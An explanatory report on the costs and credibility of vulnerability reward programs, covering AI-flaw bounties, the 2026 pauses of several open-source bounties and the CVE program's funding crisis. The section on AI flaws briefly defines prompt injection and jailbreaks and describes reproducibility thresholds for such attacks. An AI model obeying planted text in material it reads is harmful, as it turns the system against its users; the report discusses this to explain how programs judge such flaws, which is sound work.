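# Keeping vulnerability reward programs for AI systems funded and credible

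## What is a vulnerability reward program, and what does it cost to run one for AI?

A vulnerability reward program, often called a bug bounty, is a standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws in a product. Google started its program in 2010 and paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI developers now make the same kind of offer for their models and the products built on them. Their staff test a product before release but cannot foresee every use or attack, and outsiders with other skills will try things the staff did not.

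The size of the rewards is a poor guide to what a program costs. For each report that earns a reward, someone usually has to read several that do not, and each confirmed flaw still needs a fix.

### The life of a report

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, have described in unusual detail how they handle reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a post by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg on daniel.haxx.se, describes the steps a report went through as of September 2025.

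When a researcher outside the curl project finds what looks like a security problem in its code, they submit a report through HackerOne, a commercial platform that hosts vulnerability reward programs. Only the researcher and curl's security team can see the report. At the time, the team had seven experienced maintainers, and one of them usually answered within an hour.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. At curl this took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports failed at this stage. Some described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, and the team moved those to its public bug tracker. A small fraction were valid, meaning triage confirmed that they described real flaws within the program's rules. The team and the researcher agreed on a severity for each of these, from low to critical.

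Remediation means fixing a confirmed flaw or reducing the harm it can do. For low- or medium-severity flaws, curl's team put the fix into the public code early, without mentioning security, so it got some testing before the next release. For the rare serious flaw, they held the fix back until about 48 hours before release to give attackers less time to notice it.

On release day the team published an advisory that explained the mistake, listed the affected versions and credited the researcher. Each advisory carried an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The team also made the original report public.

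Once the report was public, the researcher could claim a payment based on the bug's severity from a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. The fund was the sponsor, which supplies a program's money, and curl was the operator, which receives and judges the reports. A large company usually does both. At curl, the fund paid researchers, while the maintainers triaged reports and fixed bugs.

Government advice follows much the same sequence. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, suggests replying to researchers within two or three business days and letting them check the fix. It advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, which the release notes don't mention. It also recommends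 a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who follow the program's rules. Probing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws, so in the guide's sample wording the supplier declares research that follows the rules "to be authorized".

### Disclosure programs, red teams and contests

A vulnerability disclosure program provides a channel and rules for reporting flaws but doesn't promise payment. US federal civilian agencies must publish a disclosure policy, and so must suppliers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Rewards are optional. CISA (2025) runs a reporting platform for federal agencies that helps with intake and triage and passes on any reward payments, but each agency sets and funds its own rewards. curl has closed its bounty but still takes reports under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which doesn't allow reports by email because the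 team loses track of them. The maintainers still have to read the reports they receive and make any fixes needed.

A contracted red team is a group of specialists a developer hires to attack its system. The developer chooses them and pays for their time whether or not they find anything. A reward program pays researchers only for results, so they bear the risk of working unpaid.

A one-off contest also pays by result, but it closes on a set date. The Pentagon ran one in April and May 2016, the US federal government's first bug bounty. About 1,400 people registered, and 250 of them filed at least one report. The US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the contract with HackerOne cost $150,000, about half of which went to researchers. They found 138 valid flaws that earlier penetration tests had missed, at under $1,100 each.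 The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit.

That comparison slightly favors the contest. The $1 million is the department's own estimate, while the $150,000 was the contract price. The $1,100 figure also leaves out the time of the team the department kept on standby to fix flaws as they came in. But a contest has one clear financial advantage, which is that its sponsor knows when the reports will stop, whereas a standing program promises to keep judging and paying for them as long as the offer is open.

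### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

An AI flaw is a behaviour or weakness of an AI system that can cause harm, whether or not it is a conventional security bug. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of how people report such flaws, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Its findings and the developers' own rules point to several ways in which AI flaws fit badly into a process designed for software.

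First, the outputs are probabilistic. A typical software bug appears whenever someone repeats the right steps, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. A program therefore needs a rule for how often an attack must work to qualify. OpenAI (2026) sets the threshold at 50% of the time or more for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads and the system obeys it. Reviewers need to repeat an attack to check whether it qualifies. If an attack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who tries it once has a 50% chance of missing it, but after five independent tries that chance falls to about 3%.

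The reviewer also has to test the right system. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need all these details, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and the shorter ones are easier for researchers to fill in but leave reviewers with more to find out.

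Second, people dispute severity. Software has a widely used scoring standard, CVSS, which estimates a flaw's technical impact and how likely attackers are to exploit it. The AI reporting systems in the survey used incompatible lists of flaws and harms, and deciding what counts as a flaw requires a judgement about how an AI system ought to behave. For example, OpenAI does not pay for getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. A researcher may still think such output breaks a rule, even if the company considers it harmless. Rewards usually rise with severity, so these disagreements also affect how much researchers are paid.

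Third, there is often no faulty line of code to correct, so a fix may mean retraining the model or adding a filter that screens requests and answers. The rules of OpenAI's first bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted by TechTarget). Google reasoned similarly two years later. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked users to report harmful content through the feedback button inside each product, which records the context and model version that safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

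OpenAI has since softened its position. Its 2026 program may reward flaws outside the listed categories if they open a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, remain outside that program, although the company runs private campaigns on some of them. So the AI flaws that most resemble software bugs still fit most easily into an open program.

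Fourth, one flaw may affect several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when both companies' models plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher has to notify each company separately, on a different form each time, and each company triages the report itself. For conventional software, bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate a case among many suppliers, but few AI researchers seem to know of them.

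If a model produces sexual images of children, merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, but few of the surveyed systems warn researchers about this before they attach files.

### What a year costs

The annual cost of a program, *C*, is the sum of four parts:

*C* = *n·t·w* + *n·v·b* + *n·v·r* + *F*

- *n* is the number of reports in the year.
- *t* is the average time to triage one report, in hours.
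- *w* is the cost of an hour of triage.
- *v* is the share of reports that are valid.
- *b* is the average reward for a valid report.
- *r* is the average cost of remediation for a valid report.
- *F* is the fixed cost of the platform and permanent staff.

A vulnerability reward program pays for triage, rewards and remediation. The cost of triage depends on all the reports that arrive, while the cost of rewards and remediation depends only on the valid ones.

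Suppose a program receives 600 reports a year and spends two hours on each at $80 an hour. Only 30 of the reports (5%) are valid. The average reward is $1,000, each fix costs $1,600, and fixed costs are $50,000 a year. The program then costs $224,000 a year, and rewards make up 13% of that.

If 1,800 reports arrive and the same 30 are valid, the total cost rises to $416,000, even though the rewards have not changed. In the last column of the table, the extra reports are valid at the same rate as the original ones, so 90 are valid.

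| Invented example | 600 reports, 30 valid | 1,800 reports, 30 valid | 1,800 reports, 90 valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | $96,000 | $288,000 | $288,000 |
| Rewards | $30,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Remediation | $48,000 | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| Platform and staff | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$224,000** | **$416,000** | **$572,000** |

The triage cost divided by the number of valid reports, *t·w/v*, is what the program spends to find one valid report. It is $3,200 in the first column and $9,600 in the second, where the program spends almost ten times as much on finding a valid report as on rewarding it.

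The inputs are realistic. OpenAI's first 14 rewards in 2023 averaged $1,287.50, according to SC Media. Google's cloud program alone handled 1,774 reports in 2025, according to heise's *Google*. Sorting reports normally takes "hundreds of man hours", according to a Department of Defense account of the 2016 contest. That would be less than an hour for each of the 1,189 reports the contest received, but curl's maintainers often needed far longer per report.

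The share of reports that are valid is the hardest number to budget for. It was about 12% in the 2016 contest. In a later week-long Pentagon event, which The Record covered, 349 of 648 reports (54%) were actionable. Google rewarded 62 of 192 reports on its open-source software in 2025, about a third. But in October 2026 it stopped taking most new reports because the "vast majority" were worthless and reviewers could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

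Better reports do not necessarily reduce the workload. By May 2026 curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, and their quality was higher than ever. In daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost every working day checking claims, writing patches and drafting advisories. Halfway through one release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, a record for the project. curl's situation is closer to the table's last column than to its middle one. Where maintainers do this work on evenings and weekends, *w* may look like zero in the accounts, but their hours are still a cost.

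For AI flaws, repeated testing raises *t*, and remediation could cost far more than $1,600 per fix. At ten times that figure, the 30 fixes in the first column would cost $480,000 and the whole program $656,000. But one round of retraining may address many reports at once, which would make part of *r* more like a fixed cost. We can't tell which effect is larger from developers' published reward totals, because they leave out triage and remediation.

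### Funded and credible

A program is funded if it can pay all four costs in a bad year, when many more reports arrive than the sponsor planned for, or when the valid ones are unusually numerous or expensive to fix. In the invented example, a sponsor that had set aside $224,000 could pay every reward in the year of 1,800 reports and 30 valid ones, but would still be $192,000 short of the total cost.

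A program is credible if researchers expect its operator to judge reports and pay for them as promised. Researchers need this trust because they do the work before they learn whether the operator will accept it. AI programs require more trust than most because the operator decides whether an attack works often enough, how much harm it could do and sometimes, case by case, whether it is in scope.

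A well-funded program can still lack credibility if the company rejects good reports for reasons that outsiders don't understand. A small project may judge every report fairly but run out of money or people. This may lead to a lapse, meaning a pause, closure or unannounced cut in a program that researchers were relying on. Researchers with reports still in the queue then care a good deal about how the operator handles them. When Google paused its open-source rewards, it continued to process every report filed before the cut-off date.

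## Why did open-source bug bounties stop paying in 2026?

Between January and October 2026, four programs stopped paying for some or all reports of flaws in open-source software. The curl project closed its bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking claims, which ended rewards for the JavaScript project Node.js. Google stopped accepting most reports on its own open-source code.

Three separate problems led open-source bug bounties to stop paying in 2026. Some programs received too many invalid reports, some projects had more real flaws than their maintainers could fix, and Node.js lost the outside sponsor that had paid its researchers. Press coverage often mentions only the first problem, explaining that people used AI to write worthless reports and reviewers couldn't keep up. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, for example, attributes the Internet Bug Bounty's pause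 to "an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports".

### curl's bounty, April 2019 to January 2026

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, which hosted it for free. The maintainers judged the reports and at first also supplied the money, from donations to the project. They started with a few hundred dollars per flaw because they didn't know how many they would have to pay for. Later the Internet Bug Bounty took over as sponsor. It gave 80% of each award to the researcher and 20% to curl, so the project earned a little every time someone found a flaw. By 2024 a low-severity flaw brought roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000.

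In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), Stenberg called curl's program "an absolute and undisputed success". In five and a half years, it had paid $84,260 to 27 people, one of whom earned more than a third of the total. It had received 477 reports, of which the team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and classed another 92 as ordinary bugs. Even then, 311 reports, nearly two-thirds, were neither, but the team could usually dismiss a bad one within minutes. Bad reports that looked professional and argued their case at length took longer, and Stenberg wrote that the problem got worse as bad reports became more convincing.

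Language models soon made that kind of report easy to produce. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described an example from May 2025. The sender claimed to have found a new way to attack curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, and attached a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function the sender blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

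Stenberg has published the share of valid reports several times. The figures below come from *curl bug-bounty stats*, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and other posts on daniel.haxx.se.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | about 6 a month | about 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
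| 2025 as a whole | 3 to 4 a week by September | below 5% |
| March and April 2026, after the rewards ended | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The share of valid reports fell mainly because invalid reports increased. The team confirmed 73 vulnerabilities in the first 66 months, or about 1.1 a month, and 14 more in the last 16 months, or about 0.9 a month. In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. He suspected that AI had misled many of the other senders too, but he couldn't prove it.

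Each report took three or four members of the seven-person team between half an hour and three hours apiece. Since only 5% of reports were valid, the team had to review 20 to find one real flaw, which took between 30 and 240 hours of work. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for the project.

The team tried several remedies before ending the rewards. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a user with a bad score or a ban can open a new account. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI got honest answers for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. Stenberg also asked HackerOne for better tools and considered charging a fee to submit a report. He decided against the fee because international payments and refunds would create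 more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings.

In late January 2026, Stenberg announced that curl's bounty would end on January 31. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. Besides the AI slop, he complained that human reporters were doing worse work than before, and that many would argue endlessly about the severity of a finding but almost never help fix it. In the new policy, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the maintainers said the rewards had tempted people to invent problems, leading to "overload and abuse".

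The formal notice period was short, although Stenberg had publicly raised the idea of dropping curl's rewards six months earlier. None of the four measures he listed in the announcement dealt with reports already in the queue. Nothing replaced the rewards, and the maintainers declined to help researchers get paid by anyone else for curl flaws.

The Internet Bug Bounty was paying curl's rewards, so curl saved no reward money by closing the bounty. The maintainers gave up the project's 20% share to get their time back.

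It's less clear that the money caused the flood. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that also paid bounties, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js. Over four quarters, curl's report volume rose sharply, while theirs stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that the prospect of payment explained much of curl's trouble, but he had no firm explanation for why the other projects didn't see the same rise.

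### What happened after curl stopped paying

For about a month the closure seemed to have worked. On February 4, 2026, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might make little difference. But by the February 12 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, fewer reports were coming in, although some slop was still arriving. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially".

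But when curl dropped the rewards, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Reporters might have lost interest, or they might not have found the new reporting page yet.

GitHub worked poorly for receiving reports. It emailed the full text of confidential reports, and the maintainers couldn't turn this off. They also couldn't publish rejected reports or discuss a report privately among themselves. On March 1 they returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and Stenberg wondered whether the slop would return too.

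Reports came in faster than ever, and most of them were good. Almost all the reporters now seemed to use AI, judging by the wording and by a new kind of duplicate, in which different people described the same flaw in the same fine detail. Stenberg attributed the improvement to better tools. HackerOne "did basically nothing new that could explain this", he told the Swedish magazine etn.se in *New problem*. Projects that didn't use HackerOne saw the same change.

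More than twenty projects confirmed the trend in an informal poll that Stenberg described in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a similar account from Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers. HAProxy's developers used to get two or three reports a week. Over the following year, AI slop raised that to about ten a week, and in 2026 it reached five to ten a day. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the project had to bring in more maintainers.

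Ending the bounty probably isn't what got rid of the slop at curl, because slop declined in many other projects at about the same time. A project can also attract bad reports without a bounty. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen bad reports increase by 600%.

The maintainers now had to fix flaws faster than ever before. *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, reported 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. In October, the curl team brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, the first it had rated high since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, a quarter of the number found through the bounty in almost seven years.

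Companies with AI tools found many of the flaws. Engineers at one of them, Aisle, had found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other person or group in curl's history, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). They also contributed several dozen changes to the code, and Stenberg had only praise for them. A bounty of $500 or $2,500 can hardly have been such a company's main motive. But Stenberg had accepted in 2025 that dropping the rewards might drive away some of the skilled individuals who used to earn money from curl, and the totals for 2026 don't show how many left.

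Other companies' findings took more sorting. In late October curl joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, and on November 5 the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of regular reports earlier in the year. Part of the gap arose because curl was by then setting a higher bar for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the service produced high-quality reports but classified issues as security problems far too readily, and he said the project might reconsider taking part.

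By then curl had changed its policy again. Around the third week of October, it was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from October 26 reporters should post low- or medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones would stay private on HackerOne. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so most of the work would now take place in public.

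Stenberg didn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hoped outsiders would share it, for example by checking fixes and helping to write advisories. The drawback is that attackers learn about minor flaws slightly earlier. He had also considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether. But the CVE system's appeals process allows someone else to assign an identifier to a flaw that curl has refused to recognise, and the maintainers would have to deal with it anyway.

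### The Internet Bug Bounty's pause

The Internet Bug Bounty paid rewards from a pooled fund to which several organisations contributed. Its rules on HackerOne say it began in 2013, while InfoWorld says 2012. It had awarded more than $1.5 million by the time it paused, according to the InfoWorld article quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That is about a tenth of what Google paid researchers in 2025 alone.

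In one early round, GitHub, Facebook and the Ford Foundation gave $100,000 each. GitHub's *Helping secure FOSS and the internet* explains that a panel of volunteers from the security community then set the rules and rewards. In later years, a team at HackerOne issued the payments, and it met weekly in 2023 but only monthly by 2025.

As at curl, researchers in every project could claim their money only after the maintainers had fixed the flaw and published an advisory with an identifier, a severity rating and the researcher's name. If several people reported the same flaw, only the first qualified. The researcher received 80% of the award and the project received 20%.

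Under these rules, worthless reports could do the fund little direct harm. Maintainers had to read them, but someone who had invented a flaw would never have an advisory to show, so the fund's staff could reject the claim quickly. A surge in real flaws was a much greater threat, because each one that a project fixed and published could lead to a claim. Unless sponsors gave more, the fund would have to pay less per flaw or run out of money.

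HackerOne stopped taking new claims on March 27, 2026. In its notice, HackerOne (2026) said that AI was helping researchers find flaws faster and across more projects, and that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted". It did not mention worthless reports. It wanted time to work out incentives that would lead to more fixes as well as more findings.

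Under the 80/20 split, a project received $100 of a $500 award, which had to cover the triage, the fix, the advisory and the time its maintainers had spent on invalid reports. Most of the money rewarded finding bugs, even though by 2026 many projects were short of people to fix them. Stenberg wrote in April that the rising volume of decent reports seemed to have contributed to the pause.

HackerOne may also have had a financial reason. In May, The Register asked whether AI-written reports had contributed to the pause and to a cut in rewards. According to the copy of the article on Blizine (2026), a spokesperson did not answer directly but said that bounty levels adjust automatically to what active sponsors contribute. The statement doesn't show whether any sponsor had reduced its support. The fund was still paused at that point, and the spokesperson gave no date for its return.

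Researchers got no advance warning from the rules page, where the notice appeared on the night the pause took effect. HackerOne promised to review and pay the claims it already had "without disruption". That promise didn't cover researchers whose flaws were still waiting for a fix. They had reported the flaws to the projects while the fund was open, perhaps months earlier, but couldn't file claims until the advisories came out, by which time the fund was closed.

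Instead of rewards, HackerOne offered projects continued free use of its platform, including AI-assisted triage. That may help maintainers sort reports faster, but it doesn't pay the researchers or the people who write the fixes.

### Node.js loses its only source of rewards

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had offered rewards through a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. The fund paid for the rewards, and the project's own security team ran the program. When the fund paused, the Node.js bounty ended too.

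Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer-run project has no budget of its own for rewards and did not decide to pause the fund that paid for them. The project did not complain about the reports it had received. It still takes reports through HackerOne and has promised the same response times. It also thanked researchers and asked them to keep reporting flaws without pay. The project will consider restarting the bounty if dedicated funding becomes available, and it invited companies that depend on Node.js to sponsor one through the OpenJS Foundation.

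Node.js was also one of the projects where HackerOne had seen no meaningful increase in reports. That comparison covered the four quarters before curl's announcement, so it doesn't rule out a sudden increase in February or March. But a project trying to escape a large number of bad reports probably wouldn't have promised that its response times would stay the same.

Node.js researchers got no more warning than the fund's other claimants and had the same problem with unpublished flaws. New reports no longer qualified for a reward, however serious the flaw.

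A pooled fund protects its projects against the loss of any one contributor, but leaves them exposed to decisions by the fund itself. Node.js had no other source of money for rewards, whereas curl had paid its first rewards, of a few hundred dollars each, from donations.

### Google stops taking product reports

Google funds and runs its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which it launched in August 2022. The program covers software that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project.

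The trouble became public in March 2026, when Google reported a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes some that contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that had little effect on security, such as errors in code that never runs. Google stopped paying for some less serious flaws and asked for stronger proof of others.

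Some news coverage overstated this change. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to the program, but the passage it quoted from Google's announcement was about the quality of the proof, so researchers who used AI could still submit reports if they could demonstrate the flaw.

The new rules did not solve the problem. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself. It blamed a large rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) notes that these submissions had overwhelmed both Google's engineers and the open-source maintainers who review reports.

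Google announced the change on the day it took effect, but reports filed before that date kept their place in the queue. Researchers can still report supply-chain problems, such as a weakness that lets an attacker tamper with the code before users receive it. They can send some other findings to Google's cloud or AI programs, and a separate program pays for security improvements to open-source code. These alternatives don't cover everything the closed part did.

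As of early December 2026, Google had not set a date for reopening the program. It has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, although Poireault describes the program as suspended until 2027.

Google had the money to pay for reports but not enough time to judge them. After the record year of 2025, it expected to pay researchers even more in total in 2026, according to SecurityWeek, although it had cut many individual rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser.

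Google may also have been struggling to fix real flaws. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, say that AI models inside and outside Google are finding so many vulnerabilities that the company is "completely overwhelmed" and its handling of Android fixes has suffered. They are outsiders describing a different product, and Google did not give this as a reason for the October pause. However, one of Google's own AI tools had found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications.

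### Did worthless AI-written reports end these programs?

The answer depends partly on what counts as worthless. In the spring of 2026, about 85% of the reports sent to curl did not describe a vulnerability, but Stenberg still considered their quality high because many identified another kind of real bug. Google could truthfully have called most of those reports invalid. In its October statement, it may therefore have been describing large numbers of invented flaws, of real bugs that don't threaten anyone's security, or of both, as it had in March.

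The difference between invented flaws and overrated ones matters for what Google does next. People who send in invented flaws waste reviewers' time and deserve no sympathy, but someone who finds a real mistake and overrates it is doing something useful in the wrong place. A program that pays only for security flaws has to spend time on both kinds of report. Overrated mistakes often take longer to judge because the reviewer must work out whether an attacker could exploit them.

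Curl clearly closed its bounty mainly because of worthless reports, whether people or AI wrote them. By the end of March, about two months after the closure, those reports had largely stopped. But if the bounty had still been open on March 27, it would have lost its sponsor on the same day as Node.js, and the maintainers would have had to pay rewards from donations while valid reports arrived at a record rate.

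Restoring the money would not help curl much now either. A bounty mostly attracts more people to look for flaws, and curl had enough of them in both 2025 and 2026. The team lacked time, first to reject false reports and then, in 2026, to fix real flaws. When Stenberg asked companies for help in May, he wanted them to fund developers who could share the work.

The other cases differ in the same way. If Google finds a better way to filter reports, it can reopen its program with the money it already has. The Node.js bounty needs a sponsor, which better filtering would not provide. And if HackerOne's explanation is right, the Internet Bug Bounty would still be paying people to find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, even if it raised more money and filtered every claim perfectly.

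## What did the CVE program's funding crisis show?

Node.js lost its bounty because one outside fund had paid for all the rewards. The CVE program, which assigns public identifiers to software flaws, has relied on a single sponsor for much longer. In April 2025 it was about a day away from being unable to add new vulnerabilities to its catalog, because the US government had not yet extended a contract.

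The CVE program pays no rewards. Its funding crisis is instead evidence about the cost of the shared infrastructure people need to report, track and fix flaws. Bounties often rely on that infrastructure. For example, the Internet Bug Bounty required a CVE identifier for each claim, so a long interruption at CVE could have delayed its payments even while the fund had plenty of money.

### How CVE works

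A CVE identifier consists of a year and a serial number. For instance, CVE-2024-43573 is a Windows bug Microsoft has fixed. Suppliers, researchers and customers can use the identifier to know that they are discussing the same flaw. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared the CVE catalog to the system libraries use to number their books (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. They include software suppliers, research groups, national cybersecurity agencies and bug bounty platforms. Each covers its own area, such as the flaws in a supplier's own products, and publishes a record of each flaw it numbers. There were 502 authorities at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than 530 by August, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity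 system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Organisations called Roots each oversee a group of authorities, help new ones join and maintain the quality of their records. CISA and MITRE oversee the Roots as top-level Roots.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, has a federal contract to run the central service, including the website and the catalog that collects the authorities' records. CISA, the program's only federal sponsor, pays for MITRE's work. A board of 21 full members and three liaisons, most of them from American software companies, gives the program general direction.

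Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, described this arrangement in an article for runZero (2026), the security company that employs him. CISA holds three of the board's 24 seats and cannot appoint anyone to the others, but Beardsley thinks that paying for everything already gives it outsized influence. He also wants the board to have more influence over MITRE, enough to tell it to update its website and have that happen without a long delay.

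The government's spending website lists an award of about $40 million for CVE in 2024, according to KrebsOnSecurity. That is more than twice what Google paid researchers in 2025. The contract also covers related work, such as a catalog of common types of software weakness. The numbering authorities pay their own staff, so the contract does not cover the full cost of the system.

A second US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the National Vulnerability Database. NIST adds information to CVE records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products, which many security tools use. NIST pays for this work separately, but it would have no new records to work on if CVE stopped publishing them. CVE can keep publishing without NIST's additions, as it did when NIST sharply cut back its work on new records in February 2024 and a large backlog built up.

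### April 2025

On Tuesday, April 15, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, wrote to the CVE Board that the "current contracting pathway" for the program would expire the next day. Barsoum warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The letter soon leaked. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but nobody would add new CVEs after April 16. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not immediately respond to questions.

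Late that night, CISA exercised an option to extend the contract by 11 months, until March 2026. An option is a right to extend a contract on terms both sides have already agreed to, so CISA didn't need to negotiate a new contract or invite other bids.

The public didn't learn of this until Wednesday, April 16, the day the contract was due to run out. By then, some board members had announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to take over the program. They said some on the board had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource with a single government sponsor. The foundation's website was less than a day old and contained only the press release, which didn't explain where the money would come from.

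CISA announced the extension a few hours after the foundation's launch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. CISA said it had exercised the option the night before, but the order of the announcements made it look as though the foundation had forced the agency to act, and one KrebsOnSecurity reader concluded that it had. MITRE confirmed that afternoon that it had "incremental funding to keep the programs operational".

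CISA later attributed a brief delay to a broad internal review of its contracts. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch responsible for CVE, said that "funding has never been an issue". The overnight contract extension supports this account, since CISA could hardly have acted so fast without the money. But the account doesn't explain why the board got only a day's warning. Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute.

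Outsiders also had good reason to believe the program might end. CISA was expecting large cuts and had already ended some contracts or let them expire. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had said in January that the agency should be smaller.

### A contract without a cliff edge

The 11-month extension only postponed the deadline. In March 2026, as the new deadline approached, Brumfield (2026) reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry. According to Brumfield's unnamed sources, CVE also appeared to have moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget.

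Cerkovnik confirmed in April that the contracts and funding were secure but declined to give details. In July, Beardsley still described CVE as something CISA pays for from year to year. Both accounts may be true, because an agency can protect a program in its own plans and still need money from Congress every year. Without the contract's terms, outsiders can't tell how much protection the new line gives or how long it lasts.

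They also can't tell whether the contract allows for growth. CVE published 48,171 records in 2025. In April 2026, Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, predicted 70,135 for 2026, but the program had passed 67,000 by mid-September. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a later forecast of 96,000, about twice the 2025 total. MITRE's costs may not double, since numbering authorities write most of the records. Still, a budget that was adequate in 2025 could be too small by 2027, even without cuts.

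Cerkovnik expects CVE to keep up. She worries more about whether the organisations that use it can work out which flaws need urgent attention.

### The attempt to write CVE into law

No law specifically requires CISA to sponsor CVE. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reports that two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed changing that through an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Congress has passed a version of this defence policy bill every year since 1961.

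The amendment would put CISA in charge of the program, which it now only sponsors. It would replace the current board with one of at most 15 members. CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots would hold up to seven permanent seats. CISA's director would fill the rest with people from industry, academia, foreign governments and other groups, and could remove them only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. At least five of the first appointees would have to come from the existing board.

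Money that Congress approved for CVE would remain available until CISA spent it, whereas most federal budgets expire at the end of the year. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad. These provisions would make a repeat of April 2025 less likely, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

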